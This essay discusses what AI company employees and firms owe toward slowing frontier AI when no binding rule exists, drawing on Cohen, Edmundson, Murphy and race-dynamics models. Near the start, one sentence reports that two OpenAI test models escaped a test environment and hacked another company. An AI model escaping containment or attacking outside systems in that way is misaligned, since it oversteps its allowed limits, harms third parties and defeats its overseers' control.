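# What AI workers owe for safety when no rule binds the whole industry

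## What is being asked of AI workers, and which rules exist

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, is an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI systems. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools the world would need to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A copy of the page from the following day lists 1,171 signers, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the count as 1,324 a few days later.

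The signers include employees as well as leaders who set the pace of AI development. Among the leaders are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, as Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

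That headline slightly overstates the request. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation and takes no position on changing the pace now. Someone who thinks the present speed is fine could sign it, and some signers doubt the whole idea. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he would rather have a plan than panic, although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

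The request rests on the signers' claim that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Others have put the claim more strongly. The Decoder's summary was that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally."

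Pressure, inability and unwillingness excuse a company to different degrees. People can blame a company that is unwilling to slow down, but not one that is unable to. The letter's wording commits the signers only to the claim that companies are under pressure, which leaves open how much a company could do if it accepted the loss.

The letter also does not set out what the signers themselves should do while they wait, and it contains no promise to slow down, refuse work or leave. Most of them probably gave up little by signing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. OpenAI and Anthropic both put out statements in support, while Meta declined to comment. An OpenAI or Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her employer, so her signature is weak evidence that she would give anything up.

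In the meantime, a signer who only wants a way to slow the industry down may owe no more than honest support for creating one. It is harder to say what employees owe if they think the industry is already going too fast, as a fair number seem to. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, describes many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some who want to stop training new ones entirely. The column gives no head count, so "many" could mean dozens or hundreds.

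### What an employee could give up

An employee who wants to act before any law arrives has roughly seven options.

| Option | What it costs the employee | Does it withhold labour from the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Salary, and any unvested equity (shares the company has promised, which she loses by going before a set date) | Yes |
| Refusing a task | Standing and promotion, perhaps the job | Yes, for that task |
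| Speaking publicly | Standing, perhaps the job or a legal fight | No |
| Reporting to an authority | Much the same, with some legal protection | No |
| Taking lower pay | Income | No |
| Donating equity | Wealth | No |
| Advocacy | Free time | No, so long as the time is her own |

AI workers who leave or refuse work make a sacrifice that can slow their employer. How much it does depends on the replacement rate, the share of the abandoned work that others then do. Suppose an engineer leaves 100 hours of work undone, and her colleagues and the next hire do 90 of them. The replacement rate is 90%, and the company loses ten hours. At a rate of 100%, the company loses no hours, but the engineer's sacrifice is just as large.

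The other five are burdens on the employee that do not slow the employer. Lower pay fits oddly here, because an engineer who gives back a third of her salary leaves the company with more money for chips. Public speech and whistleblowing (disclosure of wrongdoing or danger by an insider to someone able to act on it) do not stop any work on the day the employee speaks, but a regulator or a newspaper may then act on what she disclosed, and that could slow the company far more than a resignation would. They belong in this group because the grouping depends on what the employee withholds, regardless of what other people do afterwards.

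The sorting matters because the argument from competition applies to only some of these options. "If we slow down, a less careful rival takes the lead" is a reason, good or bad, against walking out or refusing a task. It is no reason against donating shares, since the donation doesn't delay the next model. An employee who wants to keep her shares needs another argument, and the obvious one is that it would be unfair for her to pay when her colleagues don't.

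### What the shares are worth, and when staff can sell them

The fairness argument now concerns publicly priced sums at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives an offer price of $83. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only issued shares, and about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares it may still have to issue. The larger figure includes employee stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Staff awards therefore make up some of the $400 billion gap, but not necessarily all of it, because Anthropic also has convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

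Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A lock-up, a temporary ban on sales, lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. For example, a hypothetical employee with 10,000 shares could have sold 1,000 that morning at the opening price of $111.50, for $111,500. She might have to wait until mid-May 2027 to sell the other 9,000, worth about $1 million at the same price. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, noted that on the day the sales opened, protesters outside were calling for a freeze on AI.

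A lock-up ends on its date whether or not the holder still works at the company, while vesting requires her to stay. People who talk about "golden handcuffs" tend to confuse the two. The listing therefore makes leaving easier for a long-serving employee, who will soon be able to sell vested shares and live on the proceeds. A recent hire can now see from the share price how much she would forfeit by leaving. For both of them, "I would give some of it away, but it's only paper" is a weaker excuse than it was in October, and it will be weaker still in May.

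None of this shows how much a typical employee has, which depends on when she joined and on what terms. Employees probably range from very comfortable to absurdly rich, and company totals don't show that spread. A duty to give that looks modest for an engineer from the early years could be heavy for somebody hired last spring.

### Fair share, partial compliance and assurance

Philosophers who write about shared duties use a few terms that a small example can illustrate. Ten households share a drainage ditch that takes 100 hours to clear. Each household's fair share is ten hours, the amount it would have to contribute if everyone who shares the duty did their part. If four households stay home, there is only partial compliance with the duty. The other six can do ten hours each and leave the job 40 hours short, or they can take up the slack by doing nearly 17 hours each.

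Assurance is good reason to believe that the others will also comply. A household that expects to dig alone may not come, even if it would gladly have done its ten hours with the others. The usual way to provide assurance is an enforced arrangement, which is a rule that binds everyone relevant and carries penalties for breaking it. But neighbours who can see the ditch from their windows may not need fines.

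Schulman valued the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies may need to coordinate. That has some value, because each signer now knows that more than a thousand others want the option of slowing down, and that the others know this too. But the letter gives little assurance that anyone would use that option when a rival is two months ahead.

The idea of a "fair share" is slightly awkward to apply to an AI worker. If an enforced arrangement slowed every developer at once, nobody would need to resign. An engineer's part would be dull: later launches, more months on security work, perhaps a lower share price. Most of the options in the table would never come up. People consider leaving a job over safety because no such arrangement exists, so it is hard to call leaving a worker's share of the arrangement, and harder to say how much of it she owes.

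### Which rules bind developers in December 2026

The EU AI Act is binding on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. It requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet these duties, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Act does not limit how quickly a company may train its next model.

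California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects some whistleblowers. Each company writes its own framework, so it can train rapidly and still follow the framework if the framework allows rapid training. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

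New York's RAISE Act is a similar law, but its main duties start on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315. Such laws are useful because they make developers say what they are doing about safety and hold them accountable for it, but they let developers decide how fast to develop AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, covers more of the American industry but is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks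 them, an external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The wording on the board committee's review of compliance is softer, and the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by the end of January. A company could meet all of these deadlines without slowing its training.

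In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three developers planned their own standards body, without government oversight, to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It could provide some assurance among its members if they let it inspect them and publish its findings. It would have no power over a company that didn't join or later left.

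On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Neither company's announcement binds the other. OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that test for longer do not lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic's Amodei goes further in his new essay and proposes letting regulators block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards, a power that La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists among his five principles for legislation.

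A law of that kind, applied to every developer and backed by penalties, would be an enforced limit on pace, at least in the United States. The plan has influential opponents, including David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, who called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He has a point about fixed costs, whether or not his conclusion is right. Two days after the essay came out, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement," according to the column that Ya Libnan reposted.

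## The tax argument: what one person owes when no one is made to pay

An AI worker who wants a law like the one Amodei proposes, and keeps all her shares while she waits for it, can defend herself by comparing the law to a tax. Plenty of people would vote for a higher tax on their own income. Most of them don't send the treasury the difference in the meantime, and they don't usually feel like hypocrites. The argument has five steps:

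1. It would be right for the state to make everyone in a certain position pay a certain amount.
2. The state doesn't make them pay it.
3. Sometimes it is right to force people to do something that they have no duty to do unforced.
4. Paying this amount is one of those things.
5. So a person can favour the levy, keep her money, and still live by her own principles.

Step 3 sounds odd because we are more used to the reverse, a duty that no one should enforce. People ought to keep ordinary promises to their friends, for example, but the police shouldn't make them. In *Bringing About Equality*, Marshall says that it can be wrong to force people to do what they ought to do for the sake of equality, and that it can be permissible to tax the rich even though it is unclear whether they ought to give the same money away themselves.

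### Why a willing giver might prefer a tax

The best-known defence of step 3 is in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "Libertarianism without Foundations" (1975), a reply to the libertarian Robert Nozick. Nozick had claimed that if helping the poor mattered so much, private charity could do it, and that the only reason to involve the state was to force people who didn't want to give. Nagel answered that people who do want to give also have reasons to prefer a tax.

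Someone who gives voluntarily has to decide, perhaps every month, to part with money she could keep, and Nagel thinks she may reasonably refuse such "excessive demands on the will". A tax spares her that decision. It also assures her that other people in her position are paying, so she won't fall behind them.

Nagel uses these reasons to argue that it is unreasonable to insist that people give voluntarily what the state may rightly take from them. This is a stronger claim than that a tax is easier to bear than a gift. The tax argument depends on the stronger claim, because a person who finds giving harder than paying tax might still have a duty to give.

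### The defences that Cohen examined

In *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, the last lecture of his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, G. A. Cohen (2000) examines Nagel's defence and several others. He includes himself among the rich egalitarians he questions, since he earned a fairly high income and gave away only a small fraction of it. He accepts that they sincerely believe in equality, but is puzzled by how they can think they live up to it. He doesn't ask how much blame they deserve.

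Whether an egalitarian has a duty to give away her money depends largely on why she wants equality. A person can think London would look better with more neo-Gothic buildings and have no duty to campaign for them. Similarly, someone who merely thinks equality would be good can say she has no duty to give her money away. Someone who thinks inequality is unjust will find this harder to say, because she is keeping money she believes an injustice gave her when she could give it to people who lost by it.

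She might say that her gift would be too small to matter. Cohen replies that she can change many people's lives without changing the national total. He adds that nearly all rich egalitarians already give something, and someone who gives $500 can't plausibly say that $50,000 would be too little to matter. He grants that the defence is stronger for someone who cares about the gap between rich and poor as such, because even a great fortune hardly narrows it. It is much weaker for someone who cares about how badly off the poorest are, because getting twenty people out of misery is important even if they are a tiny fraction of five million.

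Another defence is that equality is the state's job. Cohen takes this from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a state must treat its citizens with equal concern because it claims the right to govern them. On this view, if the state fails, each citizen has a duty to press it to change, with money or time, but she need not bring herself down to the level she would have had in an equal society.

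Cohen doubts this, though he doesn't claim to refute it. A government that guaranteed everyone a high minimum income and left the rest to the market wouldn't obviously show anyone contempt, so the duty of equality may not come from the state's authority. In Dworkin's own thought experiment, immigrants on an island agree to divide its resources equally before they have decided whether to have a state. Even if Dworkin is right, the citizen still has something to do, so his position doesn't justify doing nothing.

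Cohen is most confident in his answer to the objection that giving voluntarily takes too much willpower. A person who would hate to decide every month can decide once, by setting up a standing order at her bank. He also separates what an act costs from how difficult it is. Writing a cheque for $5,000 costs more than writing one for $3,445.66, but it is easier. Losing the money hurts just as much when the tax office takes it, so the loss can't explain why a gift is too much to ask and a tax isn't.

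Cohen then imagines a voter who finds a standing-order form beside her ballot paper. Her vote for the Equality Party will count only if it is the deciding vote, and her standing order will take effect only if the party loses. Either one would cost her the same amount. If she is willing to cast the vote, she can't refuse to sign the form by saying that it takes too much willpower. Cohen considers this point devastating, and it is hard to answer.

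She could instead refuse to sign because, unless the party wins and everyone like her has to pay, she would be paying while her friends don't. Cohen thinks this defence has some substance. When Johnny's father buys him a new bicycle, Molly's father has to explain why Molly can't have one. Molly may also grow up to reject her parents' politics and resent what she went without because of them. An unequal society also protects people badly against bad luck, so a parent may reasonably save more than she would in an equal one.

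Two other defences partly succeed. People used to wealth may suffer more without it than people who never had it. A rich person may also do more for her cause by keeping her money, if it gives her access to people in power. The second defence is suspiciously convenient, and Cohen says only that it would be dogmatic to rule it out in every case.

He never says how much weight the surviving defences carry, so the lecture ends without a verdict on whether he should have given more. He classifies the defences about peers and deprivation as making a large gift admirable but not required. They seem to limit how much a person must give without showing that she may give nothing, since most rich parents could give away a good deal before their children had to go without a bicycle.

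### Whether it can be right to force what nobody owes

Edmundson (2013), in *Ought We to Do What We Ought to be Made to Do?*, goes further than Cohen and rejects step 3 altogether. He argues that if the reasons for an act are strong enough to justify forcing someone to do it, they are strong enough to give her a duty to do it unforced. By the same reasoning, if giving up the money is too much to ask of a person, it should also be too much to take from her in tax.

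One of Edmundson's examples is Oliver, a pickpocket in a neighbourhood of prosperous thieves. Oliver has come to think that stealing is wrong and that the police should stop it. He would gladly change his trade if the police showed any interest, but they don't. If he stops alone, his income collapses and his children have to leave their school, while the neighbours stay rich. Edmundson thinks that Oliver must stop anyway, and surely he must. But the example is persuasive because Oliver's money belongs to other people. A well-paid professional's salary is comparable only if she already believes it is the product of injustice, so the dispute again depends on Cohen's question of why she wants equality.

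Edmundson offers a dilemma about assurance. Call the potential giver Anna. If so few people pay that Anna has no duty to pay either, it would be wrong to make her pay. If nearly everyone else pays, it would be right to make her, but then she has the duty anyway. But supporters of a levy want the state to force everyone at once, not Anna alone, and that would give her the assurance she now lacks. So it could be right to introduce the levy even if she has no duty to pay without it.

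Edmundson comes close to granting this for traffic rules. Suppose driving on the right is so much safer that the state ought to require it, but the law requires driving on the left. Nobody has a duty to switch to the right on her own, and anyone who tried would probably kill someone. He answers that taxes are different because a bad traffic rule is a failure of policy, while a missing redistributive tax is a failure of justice.

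Elsewhere in the paper, he points out a more useful difference, which is whether a contribution does any good alone. One person pulling on a rope won't move a boulder that takes a whole group to shift, but one person's gift to charity helps somebody. This suggests that step 3 is true of some acts, and that step 4 is doubtful for any gift that helps whether or not others give.

### Does each of the rest owe 100 or 200?

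Suppose ten equally well-off people ought to raise 1,000 to pay for ten operations at 100 each. If everyone complies, each pays 100. Now suppose five refuse. If the other five pay 100 each, only five patients get their operations. If they pay 200 each, all ten do.

Murphy's (2000) answer in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* would be 100. He argues against the principle that a person must keep helping others until further help would burden her as much as it benefits them. Under that principle, each of the five would have to pay 200, and if nine people refused, the tenth might have to pay the whole 1,000. Murphy proposes adding what he calls a compliance condition. According to a review of the book, this means that the demands on a person who complies should not exceed what they would be if everyone did.

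Murphy objects that the original principle is unfair to people who comply, because it demands more of them when others don't. Many other critics complain that the principle asks too much, but Murphy thinks this complaint does little more than endorse the status quo. He sees helping others as a shared responsibility, in which one person's share doesn't grow when somebody else drops out. His condition therefore still allows large demands. If a person's share under full compliance came to 100,000, she would owe 100,000.

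The condition also doesn't reduce what anyone owes to zero. The five willing people still owe 100 each, although nobody is forcing them and half the group has refused. The tax argument would let each of them pay nothing until the state comes to collect. Edmundson says explicitly that a person owes her full "Murphy share" even if the state doesn't demand it and others aren't giving theirs. Murphy gives a reason to refuse only the second 100, so people can't cite him to justify paying nothing when nobody else pays.

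Suppose instead that there is one patient, whose operation costs 1,000. If the five each pay only their fair share of 100, they can't fund the operation, so they would do better to pay 200 each or keep their money. The tax argument is most convincing in this case, because each contribution is useful only if the others are made too.

With ten patients, though, the five whom the defaulters abandoned can also complain. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a blog post on Murphy's view, argues that if we should not have to suffer for other people's moral failings, neither should the people who need help, who stand to suffer far more.

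Anja Karnein, in "Putting Fairness in Its Place", accepts that paying the second 100 is unfair but denies that this reduces what the payer owes the patient. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with her that the unfairness should count against the defaulters, who might owe compensation to those who covered for them. In the example, each of the five would pay 200 and could then hold a defaulter responsible for 100 of it. Finley concludes that a defaulter wrongs both the people he fails to help and the people who have to do his part.

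A defaulter might reply that he hasn't added to anyone's burden. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, who can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three while the other two do nothing. Each idle swimmer can truthfully tell the first, "Had I alone joined in, you would still have saved three." Finley answers that each idle swimmer helps to cause the extra burden, just as a person who votes for the winning candidate helps to cause the victory even if the candidate would have won without her.

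Finley leaves open how much of other people's unpaid shares a person must cover. He reports an intermediate view from Joe Horton, on which unfairness is a reason against requiring her to pay more than her share, and a stronger reason the more she would have to pay. So she might owe 200 when five people refuse to pay, but not 1,000 when nine refuse.

The political philosopher David Miller defends a weaker form of the fair-share limit than Murphy does. Like Murphy, he objects that a duty to take up slack is too demanding for conscientious people and seems to excuse the negligent. Zofia Stemplowska, who writes about how countries should share the protection of refugees, reads Miller as holding that nobody has an *enforceable* duty to exceed her fair share, though a humanitarian obligation to do more remains. She defends the "responsive view" that the duty to take up slack can be enforceable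 under certain further conditions.

In the example, Miller would not let the state take a second 100 from each of the five, and Stemplowska might. This disagreement matters a great deal to a government deciding whom to compel, but much less to one of the five deciding what to do with her own money, because both philosophers would say she has a moral reason to pay more than 100.

*Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011) makes a similar case about climate change. It concedes that it is unfair for some countries to make up for others' failure to cut emissions, but argues that they have a reason to do so anyway, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. This seems right when the need is urgent and the extra cost is modest, and in that case 200 looks like a better answer than 100. The answer is much less clear when the extra cost is severe.

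### What this means for an employee's shares

An employee's gift of equity would be what Edmundson calls a substitute performance, something a person does in place of the act that the law should have required. It would not be a missing tax payment, because an enforced slowdown would not collect shares from anyone. Someone who favours an income tax can use its rate to calculate a substitute donation, but a limit on the pace of AI development has no rate from which to calculate how much equity to give.

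Cohen suggests a way to put a figure on what one person owes. He asks rich egalitarians why they don't give away the extra wealth they wouldn't have in a just society. For an AI worker, the extra is the part of her holding that exists only because no rule restrains the industry. The hypothetical Anthropic employee from earlier has 10,000 shares, worth $1,115,000 at the opening price. If she believes that an enforced slowdown would have cut the price by a fifth, her extra is $223,000.

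The one-fifth figure is invented, and a real employee would also have to guess. She might conclude that the rules would raise the share price by keeping out smaller rivals, in which case she would have nothing to donate under this method. Still, most people who say their company is growing too fast presumably think some of its value comes from the excess growth.

Whether she owes the $223,000 depends, as it did for Cohen's egalitarians, on what she thinks is wrong. If she thinks only that a slower industry would be wiser, her view is like a neo-Gothic enthusiast's view of London, and it commits her to very little. If she thinks the industry is imposing serious risks on people who never agreed to them, and that her shares are worth more because of it, her position is harder, because she is keeping the proceeds of what she calls an injustice.

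Several of the familiar defences don't help her much:

- The burden on her will is slight, since she can give her broker one instruction to transfer a fixed percentage of the shares as they vest or as the lock-up ends.
- The drop-in-the-ocean defence depends on her aim. $223,000 won't measurably slow a trillion-dollar company, but it could probably pay somebody to test AI models for dangerous behaviour for a year.
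- If she says that the pace of AI is a matter for governments, she is taking Dworkin's line, and she then owes some real effort to change what governments do. Signing a letter that her employer also supports is a small instalment.

The defence about peers is more persuasive, since her colleagues may soon be buying houses that she can't afford. But she would have about $890,000 left before tax, so she would mainly lose her place in an unusually rich group. The defence is stronger for a recent hire with debts and few vested shares, although a fifth of a small holding is a small sum. Either employee could reasonably keep a reserve so that she can afford to resign or speak out later. This is a version of Cohen's point about keeping money for the sake of the cause, and it justifies keeping a year or two of living costs more easily than keeping a million dollars.

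Her colleagues' behaviour affects how much she owes. Suppose 1,000 employees with equal holdings share her view and only 100 of them give. Murphy would still ask her for $223,000. For the 100 to make up the whole shortfall, each would have to give ten times as much, or $2.23 million, which is twice what she has. Nobody could reasonably ask that of her, but it is an open question whether she should give somewhat more than a fifth of her holdings. Karnein's argument gives her a reason to, if the money would protect people who are otherwise at risk.

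The argument so far treats the gift as a way of helping, but Murphy doesn't apply his limit to duties not to harm. Under a rule against killing, he writes, "we are not in it together, but each on our own." An employee who believes that her daily work endangers people can't meet her duty not to harm them by donating a fair share of her pay for it.

An employee who says she holds back only because she has no assurance that others will give can test this with a variant of Cohen's two forms. She could sign a pledge to give a fifth of her shares only if 500 colleagues sign the same pledge, so she would not be giving alone. If she doesn't want to sign that either, she has some other reason for keeping the shares.

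## Where the tax comparison fails for competing firms

Companies, like their employees, can make the tax argument. An AI developer may support a law that slows every developer, train at full speed until the law passes, and compare itself to someone who votes for a higher tax without paying it early. The company has some excuses that no taxpayer has, because rivals may take over whatever it gives up and it may never catch up if it falls behind. But it may also be endangering people, which is harder to excuse than failing to help them. The company's excuses also may not apply to an employee who relies on them.

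### When rivals take over the work

Someone who sends the treasury an extra $1,000 adds $1,000 to public funds, because nobody else will pay less as a result. An AI company that turns down a risky project can't count on preventing the work, because a rival may hire the same researchers, rent the same chips and do much of it. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) call this reasoning the "replacement logic". Their examples include firms that sell weapons to dictators, doctors who overprescribe opioids and farmers who keep animals in cages. The reasoning can still be correct, even though these examples involve harmful conduct.

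Suppose a firm gives up 10 units of risky work, each of which would have added one unit of risk. Rivals replace a share r of that work, and their work is k times as risky as the firm's. They add 10rk units of risk, so the total falls by 10(1 − rk). The values below are illustrative.

| Share that rivals replace (r) | Riskiness of rivals' work (k) | Net cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 10 |
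| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

With a replacement rate of 90% and equally careful rivals, the firm gives up ten units of work to remove one unit of risk. If the rivals' work is 20% riskier, giving up that work slightly increases total risk. This happens whenever rk, the replacement rate times the relative riskiness of the rivals' work, is above 1. At a replacement rate of 90%, rivals need to be only about 11% riskier, but at 50% they would have to be more than twice as risky. So a company that relies on this excuse needs to show that its rivals would replace nearly all the work it gave up, not just that they are careless.

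The excuse also can't be true of every company. If company A is right that B's work is 1.2 times as risky as its own, then A's work is only about 0.83 times as risky as B's, so B's restraint would reduce risk even if A took over all of the abandoned work. Each may sincerely believe that the other is more careless, but at least one of them is wrong. If every developer carries on because the others are worse, the excuse fails for the least careful developer, which probably doesn't know that it is the least careful.

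A common objection to this arithmetic is that it treats all AI work as equally risky. A thousand motorists cause roughly a thousand times the pollution of one, but the first company to reach a dangerous capability may add far more risk than the companies that follow. If so, it matters little that the followers continue, as long as they only repeat what someone has already done.

A follower can take the lead if the leader holds back. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in January and the runner-up in April. If the leader waits, the runner-up gets there first and adds the risk that the leader would have added. This delays the risk by three months, and waiting longer delays it no further unless the runner-up waits too. Three months could be valuable if somebody uses them to prepare. The objection therefore makes restraint more important for the leader and less important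 for a company that is a year behind, although that company may still be pushing the leader to hurry.

The leader's restraint could also slow its rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions that companies that enter a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research. If the leader does less research, they have less to copy. If the firm abandons 10 units of work and its rivals do 2 fewer units of equally risky work as a result, the replacement rate is minus 20% and total risk falls by 12 units.

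Replacement matters only for work that a company gives up. A company that still does all 10 units, but makes each one 20% less risky, cuts the total risk by the equivalent of 2 units and leaves nothing for a rival to take over. Better security and more testing often work this way. They cost money and take some time, and if the delay is long enough to lose customers, replacement becomes a problem again. Otherwise, "somebody else would do it" is a poor reason to skimp on them.

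### When a company falls behind

A taxpayer who gives $1,000 this year can give again next year, but a company that slows down now may lose its lead and, with it, any chance to make a difference by slowing down later.

Thomas Hobbes described an extreme case of this in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). By laws of nature he meant rules for living in peace, such as keeping agreements and treating other people as equals. He thought people must always want everyone to follow these rules, but need not always act on them. Someone who followed them where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin."

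Hobbes's excuse is narrow. It ends once a person has "sufficient security" that others will comply, and even before then he demands a sincere and constant effort. A company excused from slowing down would still have to work for an enforced arrangement, and it could hardly lobby against one. Hobbes was also writing about people who faced ruin, which is much worse than losing market share.

In a perfectly competitive market, though, a small loss can ruin a firm. Firms there earn just enough to survive, so one that pays for precautions its customers don't want will soon close. Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992) argue in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* that competitive firms find it very difficult to behave in socially desirable ways. They look for a remedy in the market itself and in pricing devices that steer it. With a pollution charge, for example, polluting costs a firm money too.

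Frontier AI is far from perfectly competitive. It has a handful of leading developers, and one that investors value at over a trillion dollars can probably afford to lose some money. Its directors might answer that the valuation depends on staying ahead, and they may be right. But protecting a very high valuation is different from the situation Hobbes had in mind, since he was excusing people who would otherwise be destroyed.

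Dewatripont and Tirole doubt that fiercer competition generally makes firms less ethical. Suppose a safeguard annoys customers as much as a $3 price rise would, and the firm values the good the safeguard does at $4 per sale. The firm can add the safeguard, cut its price by $3 and keep every customer. By its own standards it is $1 better off on each sale, whether it has two rivals or twenty. Competition makes customers quicker to leave, but it also lowers the profit on each one, and in their model the two effects cancel out.

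Their result depends on flexible prices and on the cost of behaving well rising in proportion to sales. It has an exception for very ethical firms and non-profits, which may have to copy less ethical rivals to avoid losing money. The result is probably a good guide to AI products whose safeguards irritate users. It is a worse guide to the pace of development, because a lower price may not make up for arriving six months late, and because the cost of testing a model stays about the same however many people use it, rather than rising with sales.

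How much a company loses by arriving late is uncertain. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote, list the advantages of being first: patents and secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. But a later entrant knows more about the market and the regulations, and some research suggests that the advantages of being late often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

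*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a mathematical reason to value a lead. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. The teams' "enmity" is how much they mind losing to each other, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

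When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. That would give it about a 30% chance of a success worth 1, while staying behind gives it a 60% chance of a rival's success, worth 0.5 to it. Both options have an expected value of about 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to cut its safety. If the lead were only 0.15, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

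This supports a company that wants to stay ahead for the sake of safety, but a lead reduces risk in the model only because the leader uses it to improve safety. A company that always protects its lead benefits commercially without reducing risk. Cohen's rich egalitarian who keeps his money for the good of the cause has the same weakness, since he can always find a reason to delay giving it away. A company would be more believable if it said in advance which test result or capability would make it stop.

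The model is also awkward for a company that joined the race to make it safer, because adding a team can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If one of the five drops out, the chance falls to 75%. Extra teams can lower the chance in one version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Every team in the model has the same preferences, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an unusually careful team left.

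### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether a company benefits from being careful depends on what it expects its rivals to do and on how much it would gain by beating a careful rival. Axios described the industry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each company whatever the others do. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each company prefers to be careful as long as the others are. The table shows one company's payoffs in both games, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, and only one differs between the games.

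| What the two companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | 4 |
| This company is careful, its rival races | 1 | 1 |
| This company races, its rival is careful | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. In the assurance game, care is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, and care is worth more when p is higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is still worth 1 + 3p, but racing is worth 2 + 3p, so racing is worth 1 more however much the firm trusts its rival to be careful.

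Askell and colleagues use the same comparison to identify five things that make cooperation likelier. One is trust, which is a higher p. The other four change the payoffs, and in the assurance game each can lower the trust that a company needs:

- Mutual care becomes more valuable. If it is worth 5 instead of 4, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%.
- Being the only careful company becomes less costly. Raising that payoff from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect.
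- Racing against a careful rival becomes less profitable. The threshold is again 33% if that payoff falls from 3 to 2.
- A race by everyone becomes worse for everyone. Lowering that payoff from 2 to 1.5 also brings the threshold to 33%.

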